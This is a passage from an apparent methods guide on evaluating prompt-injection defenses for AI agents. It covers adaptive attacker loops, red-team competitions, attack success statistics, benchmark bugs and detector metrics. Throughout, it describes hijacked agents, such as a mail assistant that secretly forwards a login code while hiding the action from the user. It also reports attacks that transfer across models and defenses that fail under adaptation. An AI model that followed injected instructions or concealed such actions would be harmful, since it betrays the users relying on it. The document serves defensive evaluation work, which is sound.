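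- Goal: the login code reaches an outside address.
- Access: the attacker writes the body of one email.
- Knowledge: the attacker knows the assistant's tools and how the defense works, but not the user's exact request.
- Feedback: after each attempt, the attacker learns which tools the assistant called.
- Budget: the attacker gets 200 attempts per task.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the model. An attacker with full access can read the model's internal values and compute gradients. One with partial access sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, and one with the least access sees only the finished text. A test's description of the attacker should also state what the attacker knows about the defense, since attacks on MELON succeeded more often once the attacker knew how it works. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to tell human testers about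 every defense in the system. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know a system's design, so that the test measures the strength of the defense rather than its secrecy.

### Check that the attacks work without the defense

If an attack fails against the undefended agent, its failure against the defended agent is not evidence that the defense works. In the human contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, for example, GPT-5 resisted every submission in one travel task both with and without the Protect AI detector.

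The attacker's goal also has to remain possible. The Protect AI detector sometimes wrongly flagged the secret the attacker wanted as an attack and removed it, which left nothing to steal. Nasr and colleagues excluded those goals when they calculated attack success against this detector.

For a fair comparison, testers should run the same attacks on the agent with and without the defense. In another task from the contest, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. Participants chose what to submit and didn't know whether a defense was present, so the two rates come from different attacks, and PromptGuard probably didn't make the agent easier to hijack. The attacker should also get a chance to adapt to the undefended agent, or the baseline success rate will be too low.

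### Let the attacker revise its attempts

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop:

1. The attacker proposes one or more texts.
2. The evaluator runs the agent on them and scores how close each came to the goal.
3. The attacker keeps the most promising ones.
4. The attacker uses them, and the feedback, to make new proposals.

If each attempt is scored only as a success or failure, the attacker can't tell which failed attempts came closer, so its search is close to random guessing until the first success. Nasr and colleagues therefore showed their attacking model the agent's responses and had another model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. The rating should only guide the search, not determine whether an attack succeeded, because an attacker can learn to raise it without reaching the goal.

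People or programs can run this loop, at different costs.

| Method | What it needs | Effort in published tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based search | The model's internals | About 256,000 queries to optimize one short string | Unreliable on text |
| Search by a language model | The agent's responses | Up to 800 queries per case | Results vary between runs |
| Reinforcement learning | A score for each attempt and an attacking model to train | 32 sessions of five attempts per case | Can exploit flaws in the score |
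| Human contest | A usable interface and prize money | Over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes | Uneven skill and effort |

In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the human participants collectively had a 100% success rate, compared with 69% for the automated search. However, hundreds of people could try the same scenario independently, while the search ran once. The best participant needed as few as 50 queries. Only three individuals attempted all 29 scenarios, and the search did better than two of them, so a single search was about as good as a capable individual.

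Researchers can run an automated search on every case and repeat it whenever the defense changes. Human testers cover fewer cases but find attacks that the search misses. Nasr and colleagues recommend that researchers who can't afford a contest try to break the defense by hand, then release it in a form that others can easily attack.

An attacker trained with reinforcement learning can take a while to find attacks that work. Against Data Sentinel, its early proposals all scored poorly. It then found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into reliable attacks. Evaluators who stopped after the first rounds would have reported that the defense was secure.

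### Score what the agent did

Evaluators should count an attack as successful when the agent takes the harmful action, which software can usually verify from the tool calls or the state of the environment. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which most attacks also had to stay hidden. Software checked the agent's actions, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply concealed them. The mail assistant that sends away a login code and tells the user only about the meeting would meet both conditions.

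Concealment matters because users often read only the final reply, but counting only concealed attacks as successes lowers the reported success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. About 53% of those also passed the concealment check on the reply, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. An operator worried about stolen money needs the 16% figure, because the loss is the same whether or not the agent mentions it.

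The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

### CAISI's test on held-out tasks

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an early adaptive test of an agent. The test used AgentDojo and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the time one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute used a random subset of the office workspace tasks to develop new attacks, then tested those attacks on the rest.

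The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one in 81%. The testers had held out the user tasks used in the test, so the new attacks couldn't have been fitted to them. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. An attacker may therefore not need to know exactly what the user will ask. Developers have since replaced this model several times, so the 81% figure is weak evidence about current agents. But the old attacks had clearly made a model that was new at the time look safer than it was.

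CAISI also recommends reporting results for each attacker goal separately. The average success rate across five goals was 57%, but rates varied widely between goals. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and then demanding a ransom. A goal that attackers rarely reach can still matter most if the damage is severe.

### Success over repeated attempts

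An agent can respond differently to the same attack each time. When CAISI tried each attack on the five goals 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

To see what repetition alone would do, suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

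1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 0.5%, an attacker succeeds with probability 4.9% within 10 attempts and 63% within 200.

With p = 57% and k = 25, the formula gives almost 100%, well above the 80% that CAISI measured. The formula assumes that every task has the same p. Suppose instead that five tasks have success rates of 99%, 95%, 60%, 30% and 1%, which also average 57%. After 25 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on the first four, but has only a 22% chance of having succeeded on the fifth. The average success rate is then 84%.

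This happens whenever tasks differ in difficulty. Extra attempts add little on easy tasks, where the attacker has already succeeded, and hard tasks may resist all of them. With p_i for the success rate on task i and p̄ for the average of these rates,

average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^k.

Evaluators can't calculate the success rate over 25 attempts from the average rate for one attempt, because that calculation is exact only if all tasks have the same success rate. They have to run the attempts and report how the success rate grows with the number of attempts.

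The formula describes an attacker whose attempts are all of the same quality, so p stays constant. An attacker who learns from failures can do better, because p rises from one attempt to the next.

### Gray Swan's public competition

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan worked with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers to run the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. They controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code file. They could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take.

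The attackers hijacked every model at least once. Their success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not consistently safer, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

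Counting successes by scenario instead of by attempt makes even the most resistant model look much weaker. Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) emphasizes that the number of successful attacks kept growing at a roughly constant rate. But that count includes repeated successes in the same scenario, so it doesn't show that attacks would eventually have succeeded in the 24 scenarios where Claude Opus 4.5 resisted all of them.

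After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. Evaluators can therefore build a stronger starting set from attacks that worked on resistant models. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Some of the transfer may come from participants reusing ideas across models during the competition.

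Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injection, because real attackers usually know less about the conversation. But the rates average over beginners and experts, so a skilled attacker with the same information could succeed more often.

### What zero successes support

An evaluation with no successful attacks still leaves room for a success rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no success in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

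p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 629 cases, the number in the original AgentDojo, the bound is 3/629, or about 0.48%. An attacker who succeeds in 0.48% of attempts would have a 38% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

The 629 cases aren't independent, though, because they reuse 27 attacker goals. If the agent always responded the same way to a given goal, the test would contain only 27 independent cases, and the bound would be about 11%. The real bound probably lies between that and the bound for 629 independent cases, and evaluators can estimate it by grouping the cases by goal.

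The bound also applies only to attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. Nasr and colleagues ran 80 cases of the fixed attack against the undefended GPT-5 Mini, and it resisted all of them. The formula therefore gives an upper bound of about 4%, but their adaptive search reached 75%. Running more cases with the fixed attack would have lowered the bound, but it still wouldn't have applied to the adaptive attacker.

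### How developers report adaptive tests

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports several injection tests with different attackers and budgets. The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. The following results are for the model without Anthropic's safeguards against injections.

| Test | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
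|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from Gray Swan's competitions | 37 | Up to 15 | 0.1% | 1.0%, on average, within 15 attempts |
| Coding, first version of Shade | 40 | 200 | 9.26% | 31 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 40 | 200 | 56.87% | 38 |
| Computer use, Shade | 14 | 200 | 0.07% | 2 |
| Browser, attacks developed on an older model | 110 | 10 | 2.64% | 10 |

The choice of attacker greatly affected the success rate in coding. Only 0.3% of attackers using the competition attacks would succeed within 15 attempts, while the stronger version of Shade succeeded in more than half of its individual attempts. The attacker also changed which model looked safer. The first version of Shade succeeded less often on Claude Opus 5 (2.68% of attempts) than on Fable 5.1, but the stronger version succeeded far more often on Opus 5 (90.93%).

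The coding result is better evidence about the product as a whole than about Fable 5.1, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers any request that Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier flags. In the stronger Shade test, the classifier flagged about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The formula would give an upper bound of 0.1% for those requests, but they were only the ones the classifier hadn't flagged, and they came from just 40 scenarios.

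Reporting success by both attempt and scenario also shows how much a safeguard helps. A check that inspects tool results before the model acts on them cut the stronger Shade's success rate per attempt from 56.87% to 12.80%. The check would stop many attackers who get one attempt but few who get 200, since the stronger Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without the check.

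In the browser test, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded, all in 10 of the 110 scenarios. If the attempts were independent, about 23% of scenarios would be expected to have at least one success, but only 9% did. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards turned on, no attack succeeded in any scenario. If the scenarios are independent, the upper bound on the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds is about 2.7%. Testers developed these attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, so the bound doesn't cover attacks developed against Fable 5.1 and its safeguards.

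Shade's training has a similar limit. Gray Swan trained it on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new models. Shade was therefore unusually well tuned to the scenarios, but training it against Fable 5.1 might have produced stronger attacks.

The competition attacks are a fixed set for any model that wasn't in the competitions. Anthropic reports results only for such models, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than models that nobody targeted. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the 0.1% is therefore not the result of an adaptive test.

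Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, whose *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Other developers have published fewer comparable results. VentureBeat examined the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. OpenAI gave benchmark scores but didn't show how attack success changed with repeated attempts. For the original GPT-5, OpenAI had described more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers, a measure of effort that can't be converted into a success rate per attempt. Google reported improvements over earlier models but no absolute success rates. Both companies have since released newer models, so these documents may not reflect what they report now.

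Some developers now use the same outside tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, also uses Shade and Gray Swan's competition. Gray Swan had run new rounds of the competition through August 2026. Reflection is co-sponsoring a three-week public contest in which participants attack agents in the software that real users run, which is closer to an attacker's target than a simulated scenario.

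### When an unlimited attacker is the wrong standard

Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on the attacker's computing power. By their standard, a defense that a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break in a day isn't secure in the way that encryption is. An operator may have a narrower question, such as how likely someone is to hijack one particular agent this year.

Anthropic calls its Shade tests "deliberately permissive" because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and each extra attempt makes it more likely that someone notices.

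The effect of being noticed can be large. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the attacker permanently blocked with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing. An attacker who continues until one of the first two happens succeeds with probability

p / (p + d).

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding and each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the attacker blocked, the attacker has a 4.8% chance of succeeding before being blocked. With no risk of being blocked, the same attacker would eventually succeed. A test that allows hundreds of attempts without blocking therefore exaggerates the danger to an agent whose operator responds to failed attacks, provided that a blocked attacker can't return under another name.

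This argument is weaker for products that anyone can buy. An attacker can refine the text on their own account, where failures alert nobody at the victim's company, and send only the finished version. The details of the victim's system may not matter much either, since CAISI's attacks worked in environments they weren't developed for. An attacker with no particular victim in mind can also send the same email to a thousand people. At a success rate of 0.5% per recipient, that would hijack five agents on average.

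The description of the attacker should give separate budgets for practice and for attempts on the victim. For an internal agent that reads only documents written by employees, both budgets might reasonably be small. For a public mail assistant, the practice budget should be large even if each victim receives only one message.

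## How to build the test set and state the result

A strong attacker doesn't help if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. Several popular benchmarks have weak attacks, bugs that change the success rate, or metrics on which a useless defense can score well. People who build their own test sets make similar mistakes.

### A simple filter with near-perfect scores

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a simple defense called the Sanitizer. After each tool call, a language model receives the user's request and the tool's result, and rewrites the result to remove anything that looks like an injection. The agent receives only the rewritten version. The researchers used GPT-4o as the agent and gave the Sanitizer's model the same prompt on all four benchmarks: AgentDojo, InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench, and τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks to which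 they added data-stealing attacks.

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% |
| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% |

The abstract's claim of "perfect security" on all four benchmarks overstates the result for Agent Security Bench. The filter also lowered the share of AgentDojo tasks the agent completed without attacks from 83.0% to 74.1%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report no false positives, but when they examined nine tasks that failed more often with the filter, they found two in which it had removed information the agent needed.

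They concluded that the benchmarks were too easy, and tested this on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, trying stronger attacks only when weaker ones failed. AgentDojo's own attack never succeeded against the Sanitizer. Seven templates that disguise the injection as routine metadata succeeded in 12.5% of cases. A language model with information about the defense, which revised its attack up to ten times, succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%. Against PromptArmor, a similar defense, the success rate rose from 8% with AgentDojo's attack alone to 75.5% with all the attacks combined.

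### Bugs and flawed measures

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found errors in the benchmarks. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injection replaces information that the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the attacker. In a Slack task, the scoring code requires the recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right message and an extra one fails. After the researchers fixed such cases, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 72.2% of tasks under attack, up from 60.9%, so benchmark errors had caused some of the failures originally attributed to the attacks.

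Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent didn't choose them, and counts any call to one as a successful attack. Letting the agent choose its own tools cut the attack success rate from 73.6% to 9.25%. An undefended agent on the corrected benchmark had a lower attack success rate than an agent with the Sanitizer on the original one.

This benchmark also measures task completion poorly. Its tools return the same text whatever the agent asks for, so the score depends only on which tools the agent calls. Llama 70B called every available tool and got a perfect score.

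InjecAgent doesn't measure task completion, so a defense that blocks everything would look ideal. On τ-bench, an injection detector reduced attack success to zero, but the agent completed only 6.9% of tasks, compared with 51.7% without the detector.

A benchmark that measures task completion can still reward the wrong defense if its tasks never require the agent to follow instructions from other people. Pinjari and Saint-Germain credit AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark with 560 cases, with showing that defenses can do well on fixed suites by ignoring every third-party instruction. AgentDyn also notes that most such instructions are harmless and useful in practice. An agent that ignores them all can still complete 95% of a test set where 5 of 100 tasks depend on them, but at most 70% of a company's real work if 30 of 100 tasks do. A test set for the mail assistant therefore needs tasks such as carrying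 out a colleague's to-do list, with and without an attack in it.

### Errors in labels and scoring

Pinjari and Saint-Germain asked Llama 3.3 70B, which had generated AgentDrift, to review every trace against a checklist. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, typically because they contained suspicious content. Human readers checked 200 of them and concluded that the rejections were wrong. The model had reacted to the surface features that hard negatives are meant to test.

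It also rejected 96.4% of the full hijacks. It often objected that the step labels were in the wrong order, but a program checked every trace and found no ordering errors. If Pinjari and Saint-Germain had kept only approved traces, they would have had 3,582 of 4,000 benign traces, 803 of 5,536 successful attacks and 6 hard negatives. With so few hard negatives, the results would have included almost none of a detector's false alarms on difficult cases.

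Reading by hand was more useful because it showed that an early draft of the generation instructions produced correct labels for fewer than one in ten attacks. The researchers rewrote the instructions before generating the dataset.

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, describes three errors in discarded versions of a study of how confident detectors are when they miss an attack:

- The first version scored injected instructions on their own, although an indirect injection reaches an agent inside a document or message.
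- Biswas then trained a detector on standalone prompts and tested it on documents. It flagged nearly every harmless document because it had learned to recognize the type of text instead of the injection.
- The next version used existing detectors and all the attacks in BIPIA. Many of these were ordinary requests, such as one for a book recommendation, and the detectors scored the attacks about the same as harmless documents.

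The final version kept 210 BIPIA attacks that insert scams or misinformation, or that change the form of the model's output, for instance by making it answer in code. The three detectors still missed 22% to 97% of them, depending on the detector and the type of attack. A request for a book recommendation is arguably also an injection if the user never made it, so researchers have to settle the definition before they look at the scores.

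Another problem is that the study's main measure must be high whenever the detector's threshold is low. It averages 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's estimated probability of an attack. An attack counts as missed only if p is below the threshold t, so the average is always above 1 − t. One detector had a threshold of 0.004, which guarantees a value above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and also checked the scores directly, finding that most were well below the threshold. Evaluators should work out what values a new measure can take before using it.

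Abbasi and colleagues found an error in their own data processing. An earlier version matched tool calls to results by an identifier that is blank in Gemini recordings and reused in some GPT recordings, so some steps got another step's result. Their scoring also counted refusals as flags. Claude refused 174 times to judge an AgentDojo step, and excluding those refusals lowers its false-positive rate from 3.8% to 2.8%.

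### Behavioral twins

Matched cases make it harder for a detector to succeed through a shortcut. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used them to test ways of finding AI agents that employees run on company computers without approval. Its two classes are AI agents and ordinary software, but the method also works for attacks.

Three of the agents were each given a "behavioural twin", which is the same script connected to an ordinary web service instead of a language model. The twin runs commands and makes connections in the same pattern as the agent, so any rule based only on that pattern must flag both or neither.

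Canale and Soulis tested two rules based on the structure of programs and connections. One flagged 9 of the 12 agents and the other 10, but both flagged all three twins. Their own detector, which also identifies the service at the other end of the connection, found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the nine ordinary programs.

The rule that found 9 agents also flagged a software installation. Of its 13 flags, 9 were correct, a precision of 69%, but its precision would have been 90% without the twins. The proportion of twins in a test set therefore affects precision. Canale and Soulis say their test set is too small to rank detectors.

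### Matched cases for a mail assistant

The supplier-meeting task can have four versions with the same mailbox and tools:

| Version | User's request | Supplier's message | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | Book the meeting | Contains an injection | Books the meeting and mails the login code to an outside address |
| Resisted | Book the meeting | Contains the same injection | Books the meeting |
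| Ordinary | Book the meeting | Contains harmless text of similar length and style | Books the meeting |
| Twin | Book the meeting and send the code to a contractor at that address | Contains the same harmless text | Books the meeting and mails the code |

The hijacked version and the twin have the same tool calls, so a detector needs the user's request or the supplier's message to tell them apart. Comparing the resisted and ordinary versions shows whether the detector reacts to the injection even when the agent behaves normally. Comparing the hijacked and resisted versions shows whether it can distinguish a successful attack from a failed one.

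Matching can also show what causes a score to change. Biswas placed the same instructions in a coherent document and in neutral padding of equal length. At 600 characters, ProtectAI v2 gave them an average attack probability of 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding. Length therefore can't explain the difference.

For matched pairs, evaluators should report both the AUROC and how often an attack scores higher than its harmless counterpart. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and their harmless counterparts score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Each attack scores higher than its counterpart, but only six of the nine comparisons between an attack and a harmless case favor the attack, so the AUROC is 0.67. The detector responds to the attack, but scores also vary between tasks, so no single threshold works for all of them.

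A test set needs a sample of ordinary sessions as well as matched cases. If every harmless matched case sends mail to an unfamiliar address, the recipient looks useless as evidence, though it may be informative in real traffic. The matched cases test what the detector relies on, but estimating its false-positive rate requires ordinary sessions.

### Building the set

1. Write down what counts as an attack, and whether the detector is meant to find injections or successful hijacks.
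2. Create the tasks, users and mailboxes first, then decide at random which will contain an attack.
3. Give every attack a harmless counterpart from the same source, with similar style and length and the same tools.
4. Run the agent, then label each attack as successful or resisted according to what the agent did.
5. Use several models and human writers, and have each produce both attacks and harmless cases.
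6. Put related cases in the same group before splitting the data.
7. Keep some groups private, and replace them once they have influenced the detector.

In the AgentDojo recordings that Abbasi and colleagues used, resisted attacks outnumber successful ones by more than two to one. Keeping resisted attacks as a separate class lets readers calculate results with or without counting them as attacks. Labels based on outcomes still need checking. For example, AgentDojo counts a denial-of-service attack as successful whenever the agent fails the user's task, even though the agent might have failed without the attack.

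Grouping is difficult when a benchmark pairs every task with every attacker goal, because grouping cases that share a task or a goal puts the whole dataset in one group. The solution is to hold out both tasks and goals. For example, 20 tasks and 10 goals make 200 attack cases. Holding out 5 tasks and 3 goals leaves 15 × 7 = 105 cases for training and 5 × 3 = 15 for testing. The other 80 combine a training task with a test goal or the reverse, so they belong in neither set, but they can still be used to test new tasks and new goals separately.

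A private portion stops being a fair test once its results influence the detector. Canale and Soulis changed two of their detector's rules after seeing errors in their test, and say the cases that revealed those errors no longer count as held out. Publishing a hash of the analysis plan also helps. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone edits the file. Abbasi and colleagues registered one before running AlignmentCheck, predicting that the upper limit of its precision would be below 50% at a 2% attack rate on both benchmarks. The prediction held with Llama as the judge but failed with Claude on AgentDojo, and the hash shows they didn't revise it afterward.

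### What each source of cases gets wrong

Templates, generated traces, production traffic and contests have different biases.

| Source | Main advantage | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' templates | Known goals and repeatable tests | Repeated wording, often from attacks that detectors have already seen |
| Generated traces | Many cases with labels for each step | The habits of one model, which may differ between classes |
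| Production traffic | Real requests from users | Few known attacks, and privacy rules that limit outside checks |
| Contest submissions | Many people trying to beat a real defense | Goals set by the contest, many failures and few harmless cases |

In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) criticize public prompt collections because the attacks repeat old templates and the harmless prompts are often greetings or simple factual questions, so a keyword rule can look accurate.

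The paper's own test set consists of chatbot prompts rather than agent traces. It contains 770 harmless prompts selected by hand from Singapore's public-service chatbots, including complex instructions that resemble attacks. It also contains 159 attacks, which GPT-4o wrote and revised against the chatbots.

The harmless prompts are more realistic than those in most collections, but the two classes have different authors. A detector trained on this set could learn to recognize GPT-4o's writing. This is less of a concern for the language models that Le and colleagues prompted to act as judges, which weren't trained on the set. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, caught 86.8% of attacks, compared with 39.6% for ProtectAI's detector. But Le and colleagues stated in the judge's prompt that workflow instructions are harmless, and they also chose such instructions as difficult harmless cases. Another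 team's difficult cases would be a stronger test.

*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* uses a version of the LLMail-Inject contest data with 461,640 submissions. In the first phase, 50.6% got past the contest's defenses and 11.1% led the email assistant to call a tool, but fewer than 1% fully succeeded in either phase. If researchers label every submission as an attack, almost all of their attack examples will be failed attempts. Such a dataset may be suitable for testing a text filter but not for testing whether a trace detector recognizes hijacking.

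The contest's two phases also provide a test on later data. A classifier that predicted whether a submission would trigger a tool call had an F1 of 0.527 on a random split. Its F1 was 0.077 when it was trained on the first phase and tested on the second. Part of this drop comes from the threshold, but even the best threshold for the second phase gave an F1 of only 0.137.

The LLMail-Inject contest has very few harmless emails; the study found 203 that were meant to test for false positives. Biswas left the contest out partly because it has no matched benign set and partly because most of its attacks, unlike those in BIPIA, try to steal data through tool calls. Averaging results from the two datasets would hide what the detector can find.

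### Seven recommendations for trace detectors

Abbasi and colleagues recommend that evaluators:

1. Report AUROC together with average precision and precision at a fixed threshold, for stated attack rates such as 1% to 10%, with confidence intervals.
2. Describe the harmless cases behind every precision figure, and give the false-positive rate for each kind of harmless case and the recall for each attack pattern.
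3. Report the share of tool calls that use familiar tools, and include a split in which many tools are new.
4. Set thresholds without using test data, report how they work on each test set, and train with dropout if the detector may encounter new tools.
5. Include a simple text classifier to show how far wording alone separates the classes, and change cues that attackers control, such as length.
6. Compare any cross-benchmark result with a detector trained on the target benchmark, and state how unsuccessful attacks were counted.
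7. Test existing monitors in the same way, including their built-in decision rules.

The average precision in the first recommendation combines precision at every threshold for one attack rate π. If the thresholds run from strictest to loosest, with recall R_k at threshold k and R_0 = 0, it is

Σ (R_k − R_{k−1}) · precision_k(π).

For example, suppose 2% of sessions are attacks and a detector has three possible thresholds:

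| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 1% | 50.5% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 14.0% |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 2.0% |

The average precision is 0.5 × 0.505 + 0.3 × 0.140 + 0.2 × 0.020 = 0.30, although the AUROC is 0.87. On AgentDrift, the behavior-and-tools detector has an AUROC of 0.879 but an average precision of 0.232 at a 2% attack rate, where random scores would give about 0.02.

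Published evaluations rarely include this information. In the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

The seven recommendations are for detectors that score recorded traces, so they don't cover whether an agent can still do its job. For defenses that act while the agent is working, Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend reporting attack success together with task completion, with and without attacks. They also recommend testing with adaptive attacks, which the seven recommendations cover only partly, by changing cues such as length.

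### Matching the claim to the evidence

Each of the four claims about separability from the first section requires different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The classes separate in this sample | Test cases kept out of training, the composition of each class by source, and simple baselines |
| They separate on data from a new source | Both classes from a source that contributed nothing to training or tuning, an unchanged threshold, and a detector trained on the new source for comparison |
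| The detector is usable at real attack rates | A false-positive rate from ordinary sessions in the intended setting, separate results for hard negatives, and precision over a range of attack rates |
| The classes remain separable when the attacker chooses the cases | Attacks developed against this defense, the attacker's knowledge and budget, and results without the defense |

Earlier results can serve as examples of how to state each finding. A statement about one sample should name the dataset and mention any shortcut that could explain the score:

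On AgentDrift, a word classifier separated 831 successful attacks from 600 benign traces and 225 hard negatives with an AUROC of 0.999. One model wrote all the traces, and differences in its phrasing between categories could explain this result.

For a new source, the statement should say what changed and how well a detector trained on that source does:

A sequence detector trained on AgentDrift had an AUROC of 0.513 on AgentDojo (95% interval 0.464 to 0.551). The same kind of detector had an AUROC of 0.840 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks. Only 7.5% of the test calls used tools in the AgentDrift training data. These figures exclude unsuccessful attacks.

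For precision, readers need the assumed attack rate and a description of the harmless cases:

With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, AlignmentCheck flagged 88.3% of hijacked AgentDojo traces and 3.8% of 392 benign ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 32% (95% interval 20% to 59%), and it would raise about 55 alerts per 1,000 sessions. On AgentDrift, where 27% of the harmless traces are hard negatives, its precision would be 5.4%.

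This statement describes the benchmark results accurately, but it doesn't show that the detector is usable at a particular company. That would require testing it on ordinary sessions from the company's own agent.

When attackers adapt, the statement should include their budget and the effect on normal work:

On 80 AgentDojo cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro, an automated attacker that could see PIGuard's scores and make up to 800 queries per case succeeded in 71% of cases, compared with 100% without a defense. When there was no attack, the agent completed 39% of user tasks with PIGuard and 74% without it.

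### What a small team can leave out

A small team can do the basic checks with little work or computing power. It should list the sources of each class, train a word classifier, read a sample of every category by hand and run the attacks on the undefended agent. Most of the detectors in the study by Abbasi and colleagues ran without a GPU. Skipping the checks could leave the main result without any clear meaning.

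The more expensive parts are optional if the team narrows its claim:

| Left out | What the team can still claim |
|---|---|
| A second source | The detector separates the classes in the named dataset |
| Additional generators | It works on cases written by this model |
| New tools | It works with the tools in the training data |
| Ordinary sessions from the intended setting | It has the stated recall and false-positive rate on the test set, with no estimate of precision in use |
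| An adaptive attacker | The defense stopped a stated share of this fixed attack set |
| A private portion | The result describes development data if the team adjusted the detector after seeing it |

If a team can make only one addition, the best choice depends on the decision it has to make. A team that wants to use a detector to select sessions for review should start by collecting ordinary sessions. Suppose the detector flags none of 50 independent harmless sessions. Its false-positive rate could still be almost 6%, by the same calculation as for zero successful attacks. With 80% recall and a 2% attack rate, precision could be as low as 22%. If the detector flags none of 300 sessions, the upper limit on the false-positive rate falls to 1%, and the lower limit on precision rises to 62%.

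A team that wants to let an agent send mail without approval should spend its time attacking the defense. One person who knows how the defense works can revise attacks by hand for a few days. If an attack succeeds, the team knows the defense can fail. If none succeeds, the team can report how many attempts that person made and on which tasks, but it can't claim that the defense would stop a more skilled attacker.
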